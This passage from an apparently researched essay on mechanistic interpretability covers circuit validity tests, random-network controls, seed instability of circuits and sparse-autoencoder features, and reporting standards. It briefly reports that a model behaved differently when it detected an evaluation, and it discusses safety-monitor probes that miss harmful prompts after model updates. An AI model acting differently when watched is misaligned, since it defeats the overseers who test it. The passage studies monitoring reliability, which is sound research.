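- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary edges. The test compares the effect of removing each edge with the effect of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

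They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Completing repeated sequences (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing a name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
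| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The name circuit fails the independence test because the test detects information about the task elsewhere in the model, which fits the known backup heads. A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because it means only that the test didn't detect a problem. Suppose a circuit scores higher than the model on 70% of prompts, and the equivalence test allows 40% to 60%. With only ten prompts, the circuit would still pass about 85% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass, but measuring how often the tests miss a difference would require circuits with known parts deliberately left out.

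A clear effect in the opposite direction is harder to explain by low statistical power than a missing effect is. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports such an effect in the language model OLMoE. A group of heads that were often active together looked like a circuit, but the group made the model's predictions worse on the relevant text. The paper concludes that the group can't be a real circuit that the model relies on for those inputs. This is strong evidence that the group doesn't help the model as proposed, but the heads could still belong to a mechanism, as GPT-2's suppressing heads do.

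Researchers who test many candidates and revise them along the way risk a false positive, because one will eventually look significant by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses this with uncertainty estimates that remain valid however often researchers check the results before stopping.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A transformer with random weights has no learned mechanisms, so anything a method finds there is either a false positive or a property of the architecture and the input. If the method gives the same result on random and trained networks, we can't use that result to tell whether a learned mechanism is present.

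Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights, then scored automatic descriptions of the latents, as Paulo and Belrose had.

In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. To check the scoring, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time. The scores then fell to about chance. The score therefore detects some regularity, but random networks have it too, perhaps because they preserve patterns already in the text. A latent that responds to one particular word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

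A different measure, the variety of tokens each latent responded to, did separate the trained models from the random ones. This variety was greater in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas latents in the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens.

Trained and random networks also differ in how reproducible their SAE latents are across SAE seeds. The random GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues tested had few stable latents, although automatic descriptions of its latents could still score highly. Finding no stable latents in a layer is therefore some evidence that the layer lacks the learned structure an SAE can recover.

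These controls measure false positives, not the power to detect a mechanism that is present. A random network also differs from a trained one in almost every way, so it is a poor stand-in for a model that lacks only one mechanism. A trained model that fails the task is a closer comparison. Researchers can also estimate a noise floor within the model itself. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* measures how strongly each head attends to the position an induction head should attend to, then repeats the measurement 500 times with random target positions. If a head's score for the induction position is typical of its scores for random positions, the test provides no evidence that it is an induction head.

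### Following a mechanism through training

Checkpoints saved during training can help researchers distinguish a mechanism that never formed from one that formed and later stopped controlling the output. A search of the final model could find nothing in either case. If an earlier checkpoint contains the mechanism, researchers also know what it looked like and which components to check for remnants.

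*Spectral Probe-Circuits* dates an induction head from the first checkpoint where its attention to the right position is at least 50 times what uniform attention would give. In a 256-token sequence with one target position, this is about 20% of the head's attention. By this rule, induction circuits appeared within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in three models with about a billion active parameters. A similar model with no sign of one halfway through training would be unusual enough to suggest a real failure.

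Whether a head counts as absent depends on the cutoff. In Pythia 1B, three heads pass a cutoff of 50 times and six pass a cutoff of 30 times, so a head at 40 times would count as absent under the higher cutoff, although it may contribute to copying. Low numerical precision can also make a mechanism look absent when it is present. Early in Pythia 1B's training, some attention values were too small for the 16-bit number format used for the other measurements, so the study switched to 32 bits.

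Checkpoints record only the measurements that researchers choose to make, so a flat curve for one attention pattern can't rule out a mechanism that uses another. The loss on relevant examples helps because it measures performance however the model does the task. In Bai and colleagues' failed model, the loss on the middle digits plateaued well above zero, so no method for those digits ever determined the output.

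### Proofs in small models

In a small enough model, researchers can check every circuit instead of a sample. Méloux and colleagues did this for their XOR network. If none of the circuits had computed XOR, that would have proved that no set of neurons was sufficient on its own, given how they removed the other neurons. It wouldn't have ruled out mechanisms that a list of neurons can't describe, such as directions shared between several neurons.

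Checking every input proves something about a model's behaviour rather than its mechanism. Suppose a model has to find the largest of four numbers from 1 to 64. A computer can test it on all of the possible lists, of which there are about 16.8 million. If the model gets them all right, its method is general for this task by definition. With ten numbers in each list, there would be too many lists to check in practice.

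In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a model to guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the model on every input. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates this minimum from the model's weights. For example, if the weights show that a head always attends most to the largest number in a list, the program can cover many lists at once.

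Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers that find the largest number in a list, and checked that the proofs carried over to 151 random seeds. More accurate explanations gave higher guaranteed accuracies. Such proofs can test whether an explanation developed for one training run holds in another. If the guarantee remains high, the new run has the properties the proof relies on.

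A low guaranteed accuracy doesn't prove that a mechanism is absent. The program that computes the guarantee has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, and Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small, patternless errors as a key obstacle. Suppose ten parts of a model each add an unexplained error of 0.1 in either direction, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the signs are random, the errors typically add up to about 0.3 and the answer stands. But the proof has to allow for a total error of 1.0, so it fails even though the model is nearly always right. Proving that a model lacks a general method requires an upper limit on its accuracy, and one wrong answer can be enough to set that limit. Proving that it contains no unused mechanism is harder, since such a mechanism has no effect on accuracy.

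Anani and colleagues mention work that uses formal verification to certify that a given circuit stays faithful when its input changes slightly. This can strengthen the case for that circuit, but it doesn't rule out other circuits.

### Diagnosing a model that fails at long addition

Suppose a transformer learns to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with labels marking which digits have the same place value. It gets 99% of 35-digit sums right but only 2% of 40-digit ones. Of 50 other training runs with the same architecture and data, 20 succeed at 40 digits.

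The researcher first looks at the errors and finds that the model fails just as often on 40-digit sums that need no carrying, so carrying can't be the only problem. The model may be adding the wrong digits. A general method would find the matching digits by their labels, while a shortcut would find them by distance, since digits with the same place value are always the same distance apart in sums of a given length. The distances in 40-digit sums never occurred in training.

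To distinguish the label method from the distance method, the researcher inserts blank tokens between the numbers in 20-digit sums, which changes the distances but not the labels. The successful runs get 95% of these sums right, and the failed one gets none of 300. The successful runs show that the blanks alone don't confuse a model that uses labels, so the failed model's answers don't come from a working label method. The failed model might still have a label method that the distance method overrides.

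Next, the researcher looks for heads that attend to digits with matching labels, and finds them in 18 of the 20 successful runs, a power of 0.9, but not in the failed run. If presence and absence were equally likely beforehand, this would put the probability of absence at 0.91. But the power estimate comes from mechanisms that were in use, and an unused one may be harder to detect. The researcher therefore ablates the heads that attend by distance and searches again to see whether label matching takes over, but it doesn't. If this second search would find half of all unused label mechanisms, the probability of absence, from the same starting odds, is only 0.67.

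A test that doesn't depend on finding the right heads can add more evidence. With the distance heads still ablated, the researcher changes the digit with the matching label and measures how much the hidden state at the answer position changes. In the successful runs, changing this digit affects the hidden state far more than changing another digit does. In the failed run, there is no difference. If this test would catch 80% of the unused mechanisms that the search misses, the search and this test together would miss only 10% of unused mechanisms, which would bring the probability of absence to 0.91.

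Checkpoints can justify starting from better than even odds that label matching is absent. A remnant would be more likely if label matching had formed and then stopped controlling the output, but in this run it never rose above the noise floor. The researcher can therefore conclude that label matching is absent from this run, with a probability somewhat above 0.9. This result doesn't show whether the model can carry over long distances, which would need its own tests.

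Other results would have led to other verdicts:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No label matching in any test, and the same tests detect it in successful runs | Absent |
| Ablating the distance heads makes the model add the right digits | Present but unused |
| The model gets the sums with blanks right, but the search finds no heads that match labels | Present but not found |
| The search finds nothing in the failed run, but also nothing in half of the successful ones | Undecided, unless another test has more power |

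The researcher probably also couldn't reach a verdict if none of the other 50 runs had succeeded. There would be no model on which to check that the tests can detect label matching, so the researcher would have to build label matching into a model first.

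## Which interpretability findings does instability limit?

The verdict that a failed addition run lacks label matching is a claim about one run. It would stay true even if every other run had learned label matching. Other claims reach further, and instability limits them in different ways. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) raised the question early. It found that, on average, 40% to 60% of the units ranked as most important to a model's decisions changed with the seed, and asked whether an interpretation belongs to one trained model or to a class of models. The answer depends on the claim:

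| Scope of the claim | Example | What a test has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | "This model uses these heads for this task" | The search and the interventions, on the same model |
| An architecture, a task or language models in general | "Transformers complete names in these three steps" | The model's training, from several seeds |
| A complete list of features | "These are the features in layer 7" | The SAE's training, on the same model |
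| A tool's future use | "This probe will work on the next version" | The tool's evaluation, on the next version |

### Claims about one model

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an auditor finds two attention heads that carry the applicant's postcode to the decision. Ablating them removes the postcode's influence. This finding would still be true of the bank's model, and still matter to its applicants, even if a second training run routed the postcode through other heads or ignored it altogether.

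Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining why a finished model produced an output is useful for product assurance and compliance, but they object to treating such explanations as a science of how models develop their behavior.

The auditor still has to deal with variation in the search, because different prompts or settings can produce different circuits from the same weights. The wording of the finding also matters, because discovering a backup head would disprove "only these heads carry the postcode" but not necessarily "these heads carry the postcode". The finding covers only the weights that the auditor examined, so it needs checking again whenever the bank updates the model.

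### Claims about models in general

A claim about how transformers complete names covers training runs that nobody has examined. Biderman and colleagues argue that unless researchers study variation systematically, they can't know whether they are describing fundamental phenomena or implementation details.

A little arithmetic shows how weak a single run is as evidence. If a circuit turns up in all of $n$ independent runs, the share of runs that form it is, at 95% confidence, at least

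$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If every run examined forms the circuit, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all runs that form it is 5% for one run, 37% for three, 55% for five and 74% for ten. Showing with the same confidence that at least 95% of runs form the circuit would take at least 59 runs, all of which form it.

Biderman and colleagues also describe a finding that looked different once researchers studied training. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of output, which made them promising units for interpretation. Later work found that these neurons harm performance. By studying training, researchers explained them as a remnant of its early stages, which they hadn't discovered from the finished model alone.

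Biderman and colleagues propose describing mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs. But a description can be stable simply because it leaves out whatever varies, as does the one that fits both the Clock and the Pizza networks. They also note that even high-level mechanisms can vary between runs and lead to different behaviour in edge cases. Anyone making a general claim therefore has to specify the level at which the runs agree.

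Some interpretability findings are used to make claims about the world as well as the model. Bali and colleagues argue, for example, that the circuits of a model trained on data about a disease shouldn't count as a definitive account of the disease unless they recur across seeds. This is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough. If one hospital supplied most of the scans of ill patients, every run could learn to recognise that hospital's scanner. Comparing seeds can reveal accidents of initialisation, but not flaws in data that all the runs share.

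### Claims to have found every feature

SAE instability can undermine a claim that a list of features is complete, because a second SAE fitted to the same trained model can contain meaningful latents that the first one lacked.

More limited claims can hold despite this instability. If a researcher finds a latent for legal citations and shows that removing it changes the model's output on such text, a second SAE that lacks this latent doesn't refute the result. But if a researcher claims that the model has no feature for deception because none of the SAE's latents matches it, an SAE trained with another seed might find one. Barez and colleagues describe a related mistake by a hypothetical safety team. The team examines the 1,000 latents that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. A latent with a harmless description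 could still contribute to deception.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily have more reproducible latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match in another seed fell from 92% in dictionaries of 512 latents to 55% in dictionaries of 32,768, although the larger dictionaries may cover more features.

### Probes and steering directions after an update

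A safety monitor is often a probe that flags a prompt when its score passes a threshold. Developers may want to keep the same probe when they update the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether probes still work after updates to several openly available models. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, mostly left probes working. Fine-tuning often made them unreliable, especially probes for private information. Probes for whether the model refuses or complies remained comparatively reliable, so changing a behaviour doesn't always break the monitor for it.

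A probe can also fail in a way that common accuracy measures miss. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 flags 1% of harmless prompts, and a model update then raises every prompt's score by 0.1. The probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones as well as before, so its AUROC is unchanged, but the old threshold may now flag 5% of harmless prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore compares false-positive rates at a fixed threshold before and after an update. It also cites a study in which a probe for harmful inputs flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold after the model was pruned (some of its weights were set to zero). In that study, an unchanged AUROC didn't guarantee that the pruned model would still refuse harmful requests.

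These updates start from the old weights. Training from a new seed is a much larger change, because nothing aligns the new model's directions with the old one's. Researchers normally extract a steering direction (a vector added to hidden states to change behaviour) separately for each model.

Probes and steering directions don't always have to be rebuilt from scratch for a new model. Duan repaired the probes that needed it by realigning the new model's activations with the old ones, without any new labelled examples. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) reconstructs steering directions in an unfamiliar model. It describes each direction relative to the activations for a shared set of anchor inputs, so the new model needs to process only those inputs. Transferred probes and directions still have to be checked on the new model, and Duan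 recommends doing this by default after fine-tuning.

### Does oversight need mechanisms that recur?

Bali and colleagues call robustness across training runs an "essential yet underappreciated prerequisite for scalable oversight", meaning oversight that can keep up with increasingly capable AI systems. They warn that circuits without it may be "stochastic artifacts". The clearest example is a monitoring method that developers validate on one model and use on many. If the important heads differ between models, validation on the first provides little assurance about the next.

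A regulator who examines one deployed model doesn't need its circuits to recur in other training runs, and developers could repeat the analysis for every release. Recurrence makes oversight less work and lets evidence accumulate across models, which may be decisive if analysing each model takes months.

The pragmatic school of interpretability, as Barez and colleagues describe it, holds that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for future safety problems and use whatever methods help, whether or not they fully explain the model. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness and observed how the model behaved without it. They didn't need to know how the model recognised an evaluation, or whether a model trained from another seed would have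 used the same direction.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside that task. They point to SAE-based probes that worked on familiar data and failed when the data changed. Edits to a model's knowledge can likewise disappear when someone rephrases the question. A pragmatist can answer that researchers should test on rephrased questions and unfamiliar data, but such tests cover only the changes that researchers think of. An explanation of why a tool works can suggest other changes that would break it.

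### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state how far their evidence narrows down the possible explanations. They use the term "equivalence class" for the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. An ablation experiment may show that a circuit matters but still leave several other circuits in the same class, so it can't justify calling that circuit *the* mechanism.

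This doesn't amount to demanding a single explanation for every purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different amounts of precision:

| Task | What the evidence has to pin down |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two groups | The representation, up to any invertible linear change of coordinates and a shift |
| Steering behaviour | The subspace for the concept |
| Editing a fact | The individual element to change |

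Suppose tense and grammatical number share a plane in a model's activation space. A classifier for plural nouns works equally well in any coordinates for the plane, as long as it is fitted in those coordinates, so two SAEs that describe the plane with different latents could both support one. But changing number without affecting tense requires knowing which direction corresponds to which property, and at most one of the SAEs might provide the right direction for that edit.

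Research on networks that combine elements of a mathematical group shows why it is risky to declare an explanation final. Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks through matrix representations. A second team proposed a different algorithm based on cosets (equal-sized blocks of a group). Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a third team found both accounts partly right but hard to compare because the experiments used different methods. Barez and colleagues conclude that mechanistic findings are the best explanations current evidence supports, not the only possible ones.

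That conclusion is compatible with useful control, but it limits safety arguments that depend on ruling out other circuits. For example, the argument "the model can't deceive anyone, because its decisions come from this circuit" fails if a second circuit can produce the same decisions.

### The case against mechanistic explanations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the bottom-up approach will work. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. They also argue that a model with terabytes of weights can't be compressed into a paragraph without losing its rare and difficult cases, where many of the risks lie.

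Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. Researchers at DeepMind spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. The components they identified became less effective when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later reported that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, and quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to "operate at the level of most invariances".

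They don't discuss random seeds, but differences between runs strengthen their case. If attention heads change from run to run while larger patterns persist, the larger patterns are a better basis for general theories. Bali and colleagues also suggest looking for universal circuits in the residual stream rather than in individual heads.

Working at a higher level doesn't solve the problem, though. Steering directions act on patterns across many neurons, but researchers usually have to extract them again for each model. Barez and colleagues report that these directions often work less well on related but different tasks. The argument about compression is strongest against a complete account of a large model. An account of one behaviour can be short because it leaves out everything else the model does. It can also cover some difficult cases, as the enlarged name circuit did when it reproduced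 most of GPT-2 small's errors.

The record of mechanistic methods is still a reason for caution. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that current mechanistic tools gave no clear advantage to AI agents that investigate other models. Mechanistic methods should have to beat simpler ones on the task at hand, and whether a circuit passes that test matters more for its usefulness than whether it is stable across training runs.

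### Substitutes for retraining the largest models

Testing a general claim about the largest models would mean training each one several times, but developers normally train them only once because of the cost. Trott acknowledges that most models come without extra seeds or checkpoints, but replies that generality still matters even though this makes it hard to study. He adds that a study doesn't have to test every kind of correspondence between models.

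One substitute for retraining a large model is a set of small models trained from many seeds. *PolyPythias* provides about 7,000 new checkpoints from models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. A single counterexample in such a set can refute the claim that every run forms a certain circuit. The set can also show trends across model sizes, but it can't directly measure how often the circuit forms in a much larger model. Extrapolating to larger models is risky because the stability of attention heads varies with depth and weight decay, and the largest models Bali and colleagues studied had only 124 million parameters.

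Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes two attempts to retrain Pythia-160M from its original seed, one with the original training software and one with a modern version. The results differed much more than one might expect from runs with the same nominal settings. The model trained with modern software stood out on the study's main measure, which concerns how models pick up traits from one another through seemingly unrelated data. A study of seeds should therefore also keep the software fixed.

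Another substitute is partial reinitialisation, in which researchers keep most of a trained model's weights, replace the rest with random ones, and train again. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used this approach on a model previously trained on formal logic. The researchers kept its main layers, gave it new token vectors and a new output layer, and trained it from three seeds for 10 billion tokens each. The patterns of similarity between layers were very close across the three seeds.

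Such agreement can be inherited from the starting model, since the induction heads in Fittschen and colleagues' English-trained layers mostly stayed in place. Another starting model had learned a bracket language but had no induction heads. The three models trained from it formed induction heads in 19 positions, none shared by all three. Partial reinitialisation can therefore reveal variation in mechanisms that form after the reset, but it provides little evidence about how reliably the inherited ones form.

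Runs that branch off from a checkpoint will also tend to understate the variation between fully independent runs. In experiments on image networks, *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that small changes to the weights made runs diverge less when they started from pretrained weights than from random ones.

Checkpoints can at least show whether a finding depends on when training stopped. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently OLMo-2-1B reused the same components across examples of a task, at ten points in training. For completing names, reuse was between 19% and 26% for most of the main stage of training, then fell to 7% after a short final stage on curated data. On three other tasks, accuracy was near chance for most of the main stage, so ablation could not lower it much. All ten checkpoints came from one run, so anything peculiar to that run could appear in all of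 them.

Comparing related models avoids some of these problems. If a mechanism appears in several large models from different developers, it persists across changes in data, architecture and seed. If it doesn't appear, any of those changes could be the cause. Trott also notes that the available models aren't a representative sample, since developers build them for particular commercial or research purposes. A mechanism they share could depend on a popular design choice.

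The strongest case for a finding combines substitutes with different weaknesses, and the case for induction heads comes close. Researchers have observed these heads in small models from many seeds, followed their formation through training, and found them in larger models. But Biderman and colleagues note that later work complicated the link between induction heads and learning from examples in a prompt, because models can come to rely on these heads less as training continues.

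### Matching a causal claim to its evidence

The number of training runs determines how widely a claim can apply. A separate question is how strong a causal claim the experiments on each run support. Joshi and colleagues answer it with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which has three rungs. They apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports |
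|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change refusal? | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular prompt have led to refusal if the activations had been different? | The change would have caused refusal in this case |

For the second rung, the quantity of interest is the difference between

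$$p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))\quad\text{and}\quad p(y)$$

where $y$ is whether the model refuses, and $do(h:=\tilde h)$ means that the researcher sets the hidden state to $\tilde h$ instead of merely observing it. Joshi and colleagues call the exact quantity that would answer a question its estimand. A probe's accuracy is the wrong estimand for a claim about control. A layer could predict refusal only because an earlier layer influences both that layer and the output.

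Counterfactual questions are hard to answer in medicine because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. With a neural network, a researcher can answer some of them directly by rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed. The researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed. If later attention heads respond to the change, as backup heads do, the result can depend on whether the researcher freezes them.

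Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often papers claim more than their methods support. They compared the rung of each method with the rung implied by the claim's wording. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. For papers on circuit discovery, the average was 64%.

These figures are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main scoring with human oversight. When seven models each scored the claims from a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The share depends heavily on how a few verbs are classified. The study counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

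### What guidelines ask authors to report

That checklist has seven items. Authors state what they measured, which rung their method reaches, which rung their claim needs, and whether the two match. They also list the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the conditions they varied, such as prompts, seeds and types of ablation. Finally, they state where the claim stops applying. For example, a result might apply only to English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

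Barez and colleagues ask for more measurements. For SAEs, they recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, the share of latents that never activate, and the share that are duplicates. They define stability across $K$ runs of an interpretability method as

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Align}(\mathcal F_i,\mathcal F_j)$$

where $\mathcal F_i$ is the set of features or circuits from run $i$, and $\mathrm{Align}$ measures how well two sets match. If three SAEs have pairwise overlaps of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their stability is 0.5.

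*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), for example, reports that when an SAE was retrained with five seeds, an average of 93.3% of its latents matched across the ten pairs of runs. This helps readers judge the stability of the 15 latents that the paper relies on, but it doesn't suggest that a dictionary of thousands would be equally stable.

The formula covers repeated runs of the method, not repeated training of the model, so authors should report the number of model seeds, SAE seeds and repeated circuit searches separately.

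The other common request is for null baselines. Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on random models or scrambled labels and checking that its results get worse. Barez and colleagues suggest comparing the effect of ablating a circuit with that of ablating random components of the same size. Both groups also want authors to report failures, so that readers don't see only the examples that worked.

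Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who find nothing say in the claim which parts of the model they searched. Readers can tell where the researchers looked from "No deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores," but not from "no deception circuit exists." The search's detection power belongs in the same sentence if it has been measured.

Lan and colleagues want such rules to stay minimal and open to revision, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They propose a public platform where researchers can attach replications, criticisms and negative results to published papers. This would suit findings about seeds particularly well, since one team could publish a circuit from a single model and others could later add whether it appeared in other training runs.
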